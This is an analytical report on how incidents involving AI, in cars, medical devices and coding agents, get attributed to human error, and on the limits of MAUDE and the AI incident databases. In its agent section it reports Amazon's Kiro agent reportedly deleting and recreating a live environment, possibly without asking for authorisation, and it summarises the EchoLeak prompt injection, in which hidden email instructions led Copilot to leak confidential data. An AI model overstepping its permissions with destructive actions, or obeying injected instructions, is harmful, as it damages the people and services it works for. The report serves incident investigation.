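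Tesla faced similar allegations. In 2019 NHTSA received a petition to investigate sudden acceleration in the company's cars. The agency refused in January 2021, having found no fault in the pedals, motors or brakes that would explain the reports. In every crash for which it had data, the evidence pointed to pedal misapplication.

Critics can still object that a car's recorder stores only the signal from the pedal's sensors, so a fault that corrupted the signal might look like a driver pressing the pedal. Cars use more than one sensor partly to catch such errors, which makes this less likely, but outside experts need the raw data and the design to check whether it happened. Investigators who rely on the manufacturer to interpret its own logs cannot offer the same assurance.

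Pedal misapplication can also be partly a design problem. NHTSA's Williston report mentions that Tesla had added Pedal Misapplication Mitigation to its cars, a feature that aims to limit the damage when a driver presses the wrong pedal. Even when the driver made that mistake, an investigator can ask whether the car should have accelerated hard towards a wall.

### Why reopened cases cannot give a rate

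Williston, Tempe and the others became well known because an investigation or a lawsuit revealed something about the system. Suppose an agency closes 1,000 incidents as human error, and outsiders later force it to reopen six that turn out to involve an AI fault. Among the other 994, there could be no incidents involving AI faults, or 170. The six cases would look the same either way, so adding a seventh from the news would not help to estimate how often AI faults are missed.

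This is a severe form of verification bias. The reasons for reopening a case are closely related to whether a fault was present, so a fault is more likely in a reopened case than in a closed one. Lawyers take cases they think they can win. A video of a driverless car passing a school bus gets more attention than an unexplained dent. The NTSB prefers crashes that raise new safety issues.

The same cases could also lead readers to underestimate the number of faults. Williston and Tempe each involved a death. Federal investigators would have been much less likely to examine a similar failure that caused only a bruise, and the owner probably could not have paid a forensic expert to recover the data. Neither effect has a known size, so it is unclear which is larger.

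The unintended-acceleration reviews have the same limitation in the other direction. NHTSA examined those cars because thousands of owners had complained of unintended acceleration, which pedal misapplication can cause. The high share of driver errors in those reviews cannot be generalized to crashes in which a car failed to brake or misread a school bus.

The Tempe crash shows that a distracted supervisor and faulty software can contribute to the same death, and the Toyota review shows that a human explanation can withstand an expert search for a fault. An agency would need random audits to learn how often each happens.

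## Adverse-event reports on medical AI

US law requires companies to report harmful events involving medical devices, whether or not lawyers or journalists take an interest. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Some concern devices that use AI, such as heart monitors and programs that analyse scans. But the explanation in a report usually comes from the device's manufacturer, and outsiders seldom check it.

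### How a report reaches MAUDE

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries involving a medical device, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. For example, if a hospital tells a manufacturer that its monitor detected a dangerous heart rhythm but failed to alert the nurse, the manufacturer must report the malfunction even if the nurse noticed in time and the patient was unharmed. Patients and clinicians can also file reports but don't have to.

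According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE. They normally have 30 days to file, or five working days for certain high-risk events.

User error can make an event reportable, as can malfunction and poor design, manufacture or labelling. A company therefore cannot leave a serious injury unreported just because it blames the user. The rule is stronger in this respect than the EU AI Act's, under which a provider that blames the user may conclude it has nothing to report.

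Each report has an event type, mainly death, injury or malfunction, and codes for the problem. These codes correspond to an international list with 27 main categories. The categories include software, the device's output, the interface between person and device, and "usage", which covers failure to use the device as its manufacturer expected. Other codes mean that the reporter found no problem or had too little information to identify one.

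The event types don't include user error. If a user's mistake hurts nobody, the company will probably file the event as a malfunction and mention the mistake in its narrative, a free-text account of what it found. A reader who looks only at the event type could then blame the device, while one who reads the narrative would blame the user.

### The manufacturer's account

The manufacturer's view of the cause can influence both the codes it chooses and the narrative it writes. The manufacturer is often best placed to investigate, because it has the design documents and may be able to examine the device. It also has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't lead to a recall.

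Babic and colleagues found very little oversight of this process, so regulators and researchers have to take reports at face value. The team would like someone independent to investigate deaths and serious injuries before the reports are filed, although that would be hard to do within 30 days.

Some reports also arrive late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study in which manufacturers filed 22.4% of reports on high-risk devices late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices.

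Other reports cover several events at once. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended a programme that let companies submit quarterly spreadsheets, but it continued to allow summary reports under exemptions it never made public. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of these summaries. In 57% of them, the company had recorded an event "without identified device or use problem", which would give a screener neither a human error nor a device fault to follow up. In 38%, the field for the device problem contained "insufficient information", and 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The study covers medical devices in general, so the figures may differ for AI.

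### What 943 reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. A few products account for most of them. A machine that identifies microbes accounts for 319 reports, and Dario's home blood-glucose meter for 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. That figure looks too high, because the four largest product types in their breakdown account for only 776 reports, or 82%.

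These products aren't necessarily the least safe, since they may be widely used or their makers may be unusually careful about reporting. Conversely, only two reports concern the WAVE patient-monitoring platform, but both describe emergency alerts that failed to reach the intended staff.

Companies coded 91% of the AI reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports for devices without AI. In 73% of the AI reports, nothing indicated whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. None of the AI reports gave the location of the event. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether a trained nurse in a busy ward or a patient alone at home made a mistake, and the two cases would point to different design problems.

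Dario coded 231 of the 275 reports on the glucose meter as malfunctions, but many of the narratives gave user error as the cause. One person had used an expired cartridge of test strips and got a false negative. In another case, the user admitted making a mistake, and the company concluded that the device had been misused.

The explanation about the strips is fairly convincing, because an expired strip can give a wrong reading even when the meter works perfectly. An investigator could still ask whether the meter's app should have detected the expired strips, but counting all 231 reports as device failures would overstate the number of faults. In a less conclusive case, the user refused to troubleshoot with the company, which said it had too little information to investigate.

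The only two reports coded as deaths also concerned this meter. A relative reported each death, but one said the death was unrelated to the meter and the other did not indicate that the meter was involved. So MAUDE can also make a device look more dangerous than it is.

In another case, HeartFlow's software analysed a patient's heart scan in January 2019 and gave a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result was wrong. HeartFlow coded the event as an injury but attributed the false negative to an analyst's mistake. Babic and colleagues consider the injury code inaccurate because the software was not the cause. But user error can contribute to a reportable injury, so the code was arguably right.

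The analyst's job also matters. If the analyst had to correct the software's output before a doctor saw it, the software may have made the first error and the analyst may have failed to catch it. The company's explanation would then be true but incomplete. Reviewers in an earlier study classed a false negative from the same type of software as an algorithm error.

### Are use problems more dangerous?

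That earlier study, which Babic and colleagues cite, covers 266 reports on 25 machine-learning devices, filed between January 2015 and October 2021. Reviewers attributed 18 of the events to how someone used the device and 248 to the device itself. Patients came to harm in 10 of the 18 use problems (56%) but only 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). Use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

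This is a good reason to investigate how people use these devices, but it does not mean that a user's mistake is four times as dangerous as an AI fault. Of the 266 reports, 184 concerned a single mammography device, and most of those described mechanical failures, such as parts that moved unexpectedly. Only 25 of the 266 concerned errors by an algorithm.

The reporting rules could also exaggerate the difference. Companies must report certain malfunctions even when nobody is hurt, but a user who makes a harmless mistake may not notice it or may correct it without telling anyone. If use problems are mostly reported when they cause harm, the share that involve harm will look higher than it is.

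The reviewers also had to assign each event to one category, based on the root cause the reporter stated or the most significant factor in the event. Five people had heart attacks while a home heart monitor classified their rhythm as normal. The manufacturer called these use errors because the device was designed and labelled for detecting irregular rhythms, not heart attacks. The reviewers categorised them as use problems.

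The manufacturer's point was technically sound because a person can have a normal rhythm during a heart attack, so the algorithm may have been right every time. But some users took the result to mean that nothing was wrong with their hearts, and at least one delayed seeking help. This is foreseeable misuse, since a person with chest pain who owns a heart monitor is likely to use it. If a clearer warning beside the result would have sent the user who delayed to hospital sooner, the interface contributed to the harm even though the device met its specification.

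Some manufacturers consider this possibility. One maker of radiotherapy-planning software wrote that its device had worked as designed but that it would consider changes to prevent similar errors.

### What recalls add

If a use-problem report usually meant that the device was sound, devices with such reports should not be recalled unusually often. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They studied 903 AI devices, 43 of which companies had recalled, and recorded which problems appeared in MAUDE or in safety notices that manufacturers had issued in Europe.

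Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a recorded usage problem (39%), compared with 3.6% of the other 872. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with a usage problem had 3.3 times the recall hazard (the rate of recall at any given time) of those without one. The 95% credible interval is 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are also compatible with no difference or a very large one.

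The result is a reason not to treat a usage code as reassurance about the device. Confusing or fragile designs may lead to both user mistakes and recalls. Alternatively, popular devices may attract more reports of every kind, and their makers may find more reasons to recall them. Reports with too little information to identify the problem were associated with a similar increase, 3.1 times, which suggests that a usage code may partly reflect how much attention a device has received.

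Ren and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that use-related problems "most often triggered recalls". They recorded whether anyone had reported such a problem with a device, not whether it led to the recall. In a separate study of 950 AI devices, described by MedTech Dive, the most common causes of recalls were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function.

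### Navigation in sinus surgery

When a surgeon injures an artery, surgeon error is an obvious explanation. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, examines TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, TruDi's maker announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in roughly the three years before that, and it has received at least 100 since. In most of the reported injuries, the system had allegedly given the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument.

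Two patients had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both sued. The same surgeon performed both operations and had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, the company that sold the system. One plaintiff's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". A court order keeps those records from the public.

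Acclarent denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, argued that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi during operations that went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to the injuries. The FDA also warns that the reports alone are not enough to assign blame.

The rise from eight reports to at least 100 is hard to interpret without the number of operations. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) found that annual reports about surgical robots increased about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations increased tenfold. But the rate of reported injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly constant from 2007. Publicity and changes in the manufacturer's reporting practices may have produced some of the extra reports.

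To find out whether TruDi misled the surgeon, an investigator would need to compare the position it displayed with the instrument's actual position. Without that comparison, Integra can correctly say that the reports prove nothing about the AI, but the reports also do not prove that the surgeon made a mistake while the system was working properly.

Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It later told Reuters that its device had missed only one event, that no patient had been harmed, and that some incidents involved data display problems. It declined to explain each incident fully. "User confusion" may be enough of an explanation if users misread a clear display, but if the display confused them, the phrase describes the effect of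 an interface fault. The published accounts do not show which happened.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 across all devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. AI may have played no part in most of the others, but the people who wrote them may also have been unable to tell whether it had.

### One missed finding on a scan

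In a hypothetical case, a patient has a small lump, or nodule, in one lung. A program that marks suspicious spots on scans does not mark it. A radiologist, who must examine every scan and make the final decision, also misses it. A year later the patient has advanced cancer, and an expert can see the nodule on the old scan.

The hospital has the radiologist's signed report, so the human error is easy to establish. The manufacturer finds that the program ran normally. The program is specified to find 90% of nodules, so one miss is compatible with its specification. The manufacturer correctly concludes that the radiologist should have found the nodule.

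Now suppose that the hospitals using this program scan 1,000 patients with nodules in a year, and that 200 of them have lungs scarred by an earlier disease. The program finds 95% of nodules in the other patients but only 70% in these 200, because its training data contained few patients with scarred lungs. Radiologists find half the nodules it misses.

| | Scarred lungs | Other patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|
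| Patients with a nodule | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Nodules the program misses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Nodules the radiologist also misses | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Share of patients whose nodule nobody finds | 15% | 2.5% | 5% |

The program meets its specification, because it finds 900 of the 1,000 nodules. Yet patients with scarred lungs are six times as likely as the others to have a nodule that nobody finds. If the program worked as well for them, it would miss 10 of their nodules instead of 60, and radiologists would miss 5 instead of 30. The number that nobody finds would fall from 50 to 25, so half of them are due to the program's weaker performance on scarred lungs.

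All 50 cases also include a radiologist's error, so finding that error doesn't help identify the half that a better program would have prevented. The error could still be the main focus of the file, especially since people often excuse a machine when a human has also erred.

A single report could not reveal the weakness even if everyone involved were honest. Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. A program that estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease may still be right if the patient turns out to be healthy, but if it gives that estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with the program.

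Several reports might not be enough either. If hospitals report one in ten of the missed nodules, the manufacturer receives about five reports, perhaps three of them about patients with scarred lungs. If the program worked equally well for everyone, three or more of the five would still come from that group about 6% of the time. Someone would also have to notice the scars and know how common they are among the patients scanned. Published information on the device may not help. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, manufacturers reported no assessment of bias for 91.3% of the devices it covers.

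Gradual decline, or drift, is just as hard to see. Suppose the hospitals replace their scanners the next year, and the program then misses 150 nodules instead of 100. If radiologists still find half of those, the number that nobody finds rises from 50 to 75. The manufacturer receives seven or eight reports instead of five, an increase that could easily be due to chance, and each report looks like last year's. Updates also make the years harder to compare, because the reports may concern different versions of the program. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates.

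The radiologist's error could still be the better explanation for a particular case. If the saved output shows that the program marked the nodule and the radiologist dismissed it, the program was not at fault, unless it marks so many harmless spots that radiologists learn to ignore its marks. The program may also help patients overall. If radiologists working alone would miss 100 nodules, the program halves that number despite its weakness. A hospital could reasonably keep using it while the manufacturer corrects the fault.

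To find the fault, an investigator would have to run the program on many scans with known results and compare groups of patients. A hospital that chooses which incidents to investigate by what it could learn from them might consider this worthwhile after one missed nodule. Babic and colleagues instead propose that manufacturers report every quarter on changes in how hospitals use their devices, and check whether similar patients get similar results. Such reports could reveal a weakness even if no one doubted the radiologist's explanation.

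### How an attribution becomes a published cause

Researchers often count the causes given in MAUDE reports. Attia (2025), in *Prevalence and root causes of operating room fires in the United States*, studied 45 fires involving surgical lights and related equipment. These devices do not use AI, but the same method could produce misleading figures for devices that do.

Attia attributed 17 fires to operator error, 8 to defective devices and 1 to both. The cause of the other 19 was undetermined. Attia nevertheless concluded that a substantial proportion of such fires were preventable and "primarily due to operator error". Operators contributed to 18 of the 26 fires with a known cause, or 69%. Among all 45 fires, the share could be from 40% to 82%, depending on how many of the other 19 involved operator error.

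The categories also bias classification towards human error. Attia counted three fires as operator error because staff had failed to notice damaged components. The damage may have come from rough handling or from a weak design. If the design was weak, the device and the operator both contributed.

Attia worked from the reports and did not inspect the equipment. If a manufacturer writes that a user mishandled a lamp, a researcher may code this as operator error and include it in a published percentage of root causes. Later authors can cite that figure without mentioning that it is based on manufacturers' opinions. Attia supports the finding with several other studies of MAUDE, at least one of which used cases that manufacturers had reviewed. Agreement among such studies is weak confirmation, because they may all repeat the same kind of judgment. A triage officer who relied on the percentage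 would be using manufacturers' past explanations to decide whether to question a new one.

Alemzadeh and colleagues were more careful in their study of surgical robots, describing the causes as those that reporters had indicated. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, but they did not always blame the user. Among 410 injury reports, 62% involved device malfunctions and only 7% involved mistakes by surgeons or staff. Alemzadeh and colleagues also warn that events caused by human error are less likely to reach MAUDE, so a count of operator errors could be too low as well as too high.

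A closer look at several reports often found a combination of causes. In one operation, an electronic component failed and the robot could not recover. The team lacked adequate training and procedures for the problem, and the surgeon may have made it worse by working the camera by hand instead of switching to another surgical method. The patient was injured after a very long operation. A researcher who had to choose one cause could have counted this as either a device failure or a human error.

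Users may also see the causes differently from manufacturers. In *Incidence and root cause analysis of near‐miss events*, Seong, Oh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 58 intensive-care nurses in South Korea about near misses with five common devices, such as infusion pumps. They defined use errors as errors that occur without any malfunction, yet when nurses chose the factors behind these errors, 41% of responses cited frequent device malfunctions and 55% cited having too many patients. A manufacturer investigating the same events might have heard only that a nurse pressed the wrong button. However, the survey covers one hospital and relies on memory, and nurses have their own reasons to blame equipment.

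Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by recording who attributed an event to the user and what evidence they had. They could then separate cases in which the manufacturer blamed the user after testing the device from those in which it did so without examining the device, and keep undetermined cases in the total.

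## Incident databases and company accounts of AI agent failures

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer. Few laws yet require companies to report everyday failures of these agents, whereas medical device makers must report certain harmful events. Researchers who study agent failures rely largely on public incident databases, which rely on the press. If a company attributes a failure to user error, journalists may never hear about it. If they do hear about it and report it, the database's editors or software must reduce several competing accounts to a few labels.

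### How a news story becomes an incident record

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether the report describes an incident. Under the current rules, set out in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The system does not have to be the sole or main cause, and several parties can share responsibility. Editors record allegations without ruling on disputed facts, so incident titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

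Other rules exclude some agent failures. Editors normally leave out routine downtime unless a source documents meaningful consequences. They also don't usually count an event as a near miss if a built-in safeguard stopped it. Suppose an agent asks an engineer to approve deleting a live system. If the engineer refuses, the safeguard has worked, and editors would probably not create a record. They might create one if the engineer approves the request without reading it and customers suffer. The agent makes the same bad proposal in both cases, but the database is likely to include it only if a person also makes a mistake.

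The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses language models instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and the monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. One model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one classifies the rest as incidents, as hazards that could plausibly lead to harm, or as unrelated. The models then classify each article separately, and if the labels differ, the event takes the most common one. Another model summarises the event from three articles, which the system picks by how highly their outlets rank in their countries.

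The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the system is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. The model writes the summary when the event enters the database, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles. If a company or regulator took two months to find the cause, its findings would probably not change the original record.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label each incident by risk, cause and severity, based on the database's reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents.

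### What "human" and "AI" mean as labels

The tracker's causal labels cover timing, intent and "entity", meaning whoever or whatever the reports present as the main cause. The AI Incident Database gives entity totals for 988 incidents: 699 labelled AI (71%), 281 human (28%) and 8 other (1%).

The "human" label includes improper use of an AI system, malicious design and a developer's choice of poor training data, so the 28% is not the share of incidents due to human error. A correct "human" label can also conceal an AI fault, because poor training data is a fault in the system as well as a human decision.

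Many of the incidents labeled "human" probably involve deliberate misuse. The database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, about as many as it labels "human", but the totals do not show how much the two groups overlap. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the shares involving intentional harm and fraud. The trend may therefore reflect more scams rather than more careless use.

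The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database also hosts, deals with uncertainty better. It covers what the system was for, which technology it used and what technical cause may have made it fail. Sidhu and colleagues explain that annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", so they can record a suspected design fault without claiming to have proved it, and later investigators can see that it is unconfirmed.

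Even so, annotators can only be as specific as the public information allows. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. Annotators attributed the remarks to "distributional bias" (roughly, skewed training data). With the developer's records, an investigator might have found that the cause was faulty instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. The taxonomy also concentrates on technical causes, so it has no obvious category for a manager's decision to give an agent too much access.

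Coverage is another limitation. Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy in the AI Incident Database covered every incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that one of them, a taxonomy of harms, had been applied to 214 incidents.

### How far coders agree

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then settled their differences. Before they did so, their agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then compared labels from eight language models with the reviewers' agreed labels. On the causal labels, every model matched the agreed answers more often than the reviewers had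 initially matched each other.

This is weaker support for the "entity" label than it seems. The team pooled the timing, intent and entity labels into 30 ratings and counted exact matches, without adjusting for chance agreement. In the full database, 97% of incidents happened after deployment, so coders would nearly always agree on timing. Two coders assigning labels at random in the database's proportions would agree on 94% of timing labels, 58% of entity labels and 50% of intent labels, or 67% overall. The pilot's incidents may have had a different mix of labels, because the team chose them to cover every risk domain.

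The reviewers also had only the reports in the database to work from. Their agreement shows that two people read the same news stories in a similar way, but if every story repeated a mistaken claim of user error, both reviewers could choose the same wrong label.

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) drew a much stronger causal conclusion from the same database in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. Two of the researchers first labelled 100 incidents by whether they had happened at work, with a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.79. A language model scored 0.66 against their agreed labels, then 0.85 after the team revised the model's instructions using the same 100 incidents. The second score may be too high because the team did not test the new instructions on fresh incidents.

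The team then asked whether a system with the traits workers wanted, such as being practical instead of imaginative, would have prevented each workplace incident. They concluded that developers could be responsible for 74% of the tasks in which a mismatch had caused an incident. But they based this figure on a survey of 197 developers about similar tasks, and did not ask the people who built the systems involved. They also did not weigh the design against users' mistakes, such as a lawyer's failure to check invented citations. Someone who asked only about users' mistakes might attribute just as large a share of the same incidents to users.

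### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Amazon introduced its AI coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. It uses Kiro internally and also sells access to it. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud, reportedly failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The disruption became widely known only in February 2026, when the Financial Times published an account from four people familiar with it.

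Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises that account. Engineers let Kiro make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (the computing setup it was working on). Amazon employees said this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools. Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro and was tracking adoption. A senior employee, whom The Stack also quotes, told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

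Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers had inquired about it, and that the claim of a second event was "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that an engineer had been using a role, or set of cloud permissions, that was broader than expected. Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence, because "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action" could have caused the same problem. It then required a second person to review access to production, the systems that customers use.

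Neither account is conclusive. The Financial Times relied on anonymous employees, who may have known only part of what happened. Like a medical device manufacturer, Amazon should have far better evidence but also has a commercial reason to blame the user, because it sells Kiro. Amazon is responsible for its engineers, as Avride was for its operators, but blaming an engineer still protects Kiro's reputation. However, Amazon does not always blame people. After a much larger AWS outage in October 2025, it blamed a bug in its own automation software.

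The two accounts also conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon did not deny in its published statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the employees did not deny that the engineer's permissions were too broad.

### One incident in four versions

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) cites press reports for the deletion and Amazon for the user-error explanation. Its editors attached five reports, including Amazon's statement. The page's automated MIT labels list the entity as AI and the problem as a lack of capability or robustness. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) is a separate record written by a language model.

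| Version | Human contribution | System contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, description | Misconfigured access controls, according to Amazon | Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated part of the environment |
| MIT labels on the same incident | None | AI is the main cause |
| OECD monitor | Notes that Amazon blamed user error | The tool malfunctioned, and its actions were "central" |
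| Amazon's statement | Misconfigured access controls | None |

The editors' description includes both possible causes, but the entity label records only one. A researcher who counts incidents by entity will count this one as AI, and a researcher who searches the "human" incidents for permission mistakes will miss it. With only Amazon's statement as input, the language model would probably have labeled the incident "human", which would have left out the agent's decision instead. Two yes-or-no labels, one for a human contribution and one for a system contribution, would record both. The MIT team has similarly suggested scoring how relevant each category is to an incident.

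The OECD's record goes beyond the evidence. It calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", but the Financial Times reported that engineers allowed Kiro to make them, and Amazon said the role had broader permissions than it should have. The record also states as fact that there were at least two outages.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after the Financial Times linked outages in Amazon's online store to AI-written code. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before a staff meeting about the outages. That person may have been hiding a cause or correcting a hasty draft.

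Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. It said that a user error caused that incident and that Amazon's systems had allowed the error to have too broad an impact. It also said that the newspaper had corrected some of its claims. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) nevertheless blames inadequate review of AI-generated code and does not mention Amazon's denial.

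Once a story about an AI agent reaches the press, incident databases can give more weight to the AI explanation than to the company's. User-error explanations are more likely to hide AI faults before then. If nobody had spoken to the Financial Times about the Cost Explorer disruption, and no customer had noticed it, the public databases would probably have no record of it.

### Could any tool have done it?

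Amazon is right that a person with the same role, or a faulty script, could have deleted the environment. Gizmodo conceded this but pointed out that no person had done so. That alone doesn't refute Amazon, which could still be right that the choice of tool made no difference.

To test whether it did, an investigator would need to know how often people and agents make this mistake. Suppose engineers with the overly broad role carry out 1,000 repairs and delete a live environment in 2 of them. An agent with the same role carries out 1,000 similar repairs and deletes a live environment in 20 of them. Any tool could have caused the deletions, as Amazon says, but about 18 of the agent's 20 would not have happened if engineers had done the work. If the agent had also deleted a live environment in only 2 repairs, AI's involvement really would be a coincidence.

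In the same example, a correctly limited role would have prevented all 20 deletions, and a better agent would have prevented 18. Both the role and the agent are causes of most of the deletions, so evidence that a permissions fix works does not rule out a fault in the agent. Amazon has published no such rates for Kiro, so outsiders cannot tell which version of the example is closer to the truth.

An agent also differs from an ordinary developer tool because it can choose what action to take. A script deletes an environment because someone wrote a deletion command, perhaps by mistake, and an investigator can trace the command to that person. In the Financial Times account, engineers gave Kiro an issue to resolve and the agent chose deletion as the solution. The AI Incident Database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the system, so showing that it could have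 happened is not enough.

Amazon's argument is stronger as advice about prevention. Engineers cannot foresee every mistake that a person, a script or an agent might make, so it is sensible to limit what each of them can delete. A second reviewer might also stop a bad change from any of them. This may be why Amazon's engineers focused first on the access controls. But Kiro's other users may have given it equally broad roles, and restricting one role at Amazon does not protect them if the agent tends to choose deletion.

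### Who granted the permission, and why the agent used it

The first of these questions concerns people and access rules. Someone at Amazon created the role, someone assigned it to the engineer, and the engineer used it while working with Kiro. Any of them may have made a mistake. The question can also concern design, because if Kiro automatically receives all the permissions of the person using it, its developers chose to let a mistake in an engineer's access carry over to the agent.

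Amazon's explanation answers part of this question but includes little about why Kiro chose to delete the environment. Broad permissions do not delete anything by themselves, so investigators who find them still have reason to look for another cause. Kiro may have misread a vague request, mistaken a live environment for a test copy, or known that it was live and underestimated the harm. It may also have followed an instruction that most engineers would have read the same way. Deleting and rebuilding is a reasonable way to repair a disposable test environment, so the decision could have been sound given the information Kiro had.

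The request for authorisation links the two questions, and the public accounts are vague about it. A role limits what an account can do, while an authorisation request gives a person the chance to stop a particular action. An overly broad role therefore doesn't explain why the request failed to prevent the deletion. There are at least three possibilities:

- Kiro asked, and the engineer approved the deletion. This would support Amazon, unless Kiro had described the action in a way that hid its consequences.
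- Someone had configured Kiro to act without asking. The engineer or a manager would share responsibility with whoever designed a setting that allowed deletions to go ahead unreviewed.
- Kiro should have asked but did not. That would be an AI fault even if the role had also been far too broad.

The employee's phrase "without intervention" fits the second and third possibilities better than the first, but it might also describe an engineer who approved every request without reading it.

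### The records that would settle it

The framework that Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* would cover all these possible causes. It divides causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects it to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear request, misleading information or access to more tools than the job needs. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. Here "cognitive" describes the agent's observable behaviour and does not imply that it thinks as a person does.

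Cognitive errors come last in the chain and result partly from system and contextual factors. Amazon attributed the Kiro incident to the agent having too much access, which is a contextual factor. The Financial Times account points to a cognitive error, either in decision-making or, if Kiro mistook the environment for a test copy, in understanding. An investigator using the framework could record both and then look for a system factor, such as standing instructions that did not warn against deleting live systems.

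Ezell and his co-authors use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how little public information can reveal about why an AI system failed. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data. The researchers could not tell from the published advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two faults might need different repairs.

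They recommend that incident reports identify the exact version of the model and system, describe the agent's tools and include logs without sensitive details. Developers should keep fuller records for investigators who ask for them. For the Kiro dispute, the most useful records would be these:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| How did Kiro come to have the permissions? | History of the role, and how the agent gained access to its tools |
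| Did Kiro ask before deleting? | Kiro's settings, its requests and the engineer's replies |
| What did the engineer want it to do? | The engineer's instructions and Kiro's standing instructions |
| Could Kiro tell that the environment was live? | Information its tools returned, and the state of the environment beforehand |
| Why did it choose deletion? | Its written reasoning, its actions, and repeated runs of the same version |

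The log of requests and replies would do the most to settle the public argument because it would distinguish between the three possibilities. The history of the role would show who made the mistake that Amazon describes. The agent's written reasoning could reveal a false assumption, for example that nobody was using the environment, but Ezell and his co-authors warn that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. The records from that day could not establish that AI's involvement was a coincidence. Amazon would need to compare how often its engineers and Kiro chose deletion in similar situations.

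Outsiders are unlikely to see these records. Amazon says it reviews such events internally, and The Stack counted roughly one full public post-mortem a year. The records may also be kept only briefly. Ezell and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The Financial Times reported the disruption about two months after it happened. If Amazon had kept Kiro's logs for only 30 days, it could not have checked them then unless someone had already saved them.

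### Investigating without the model

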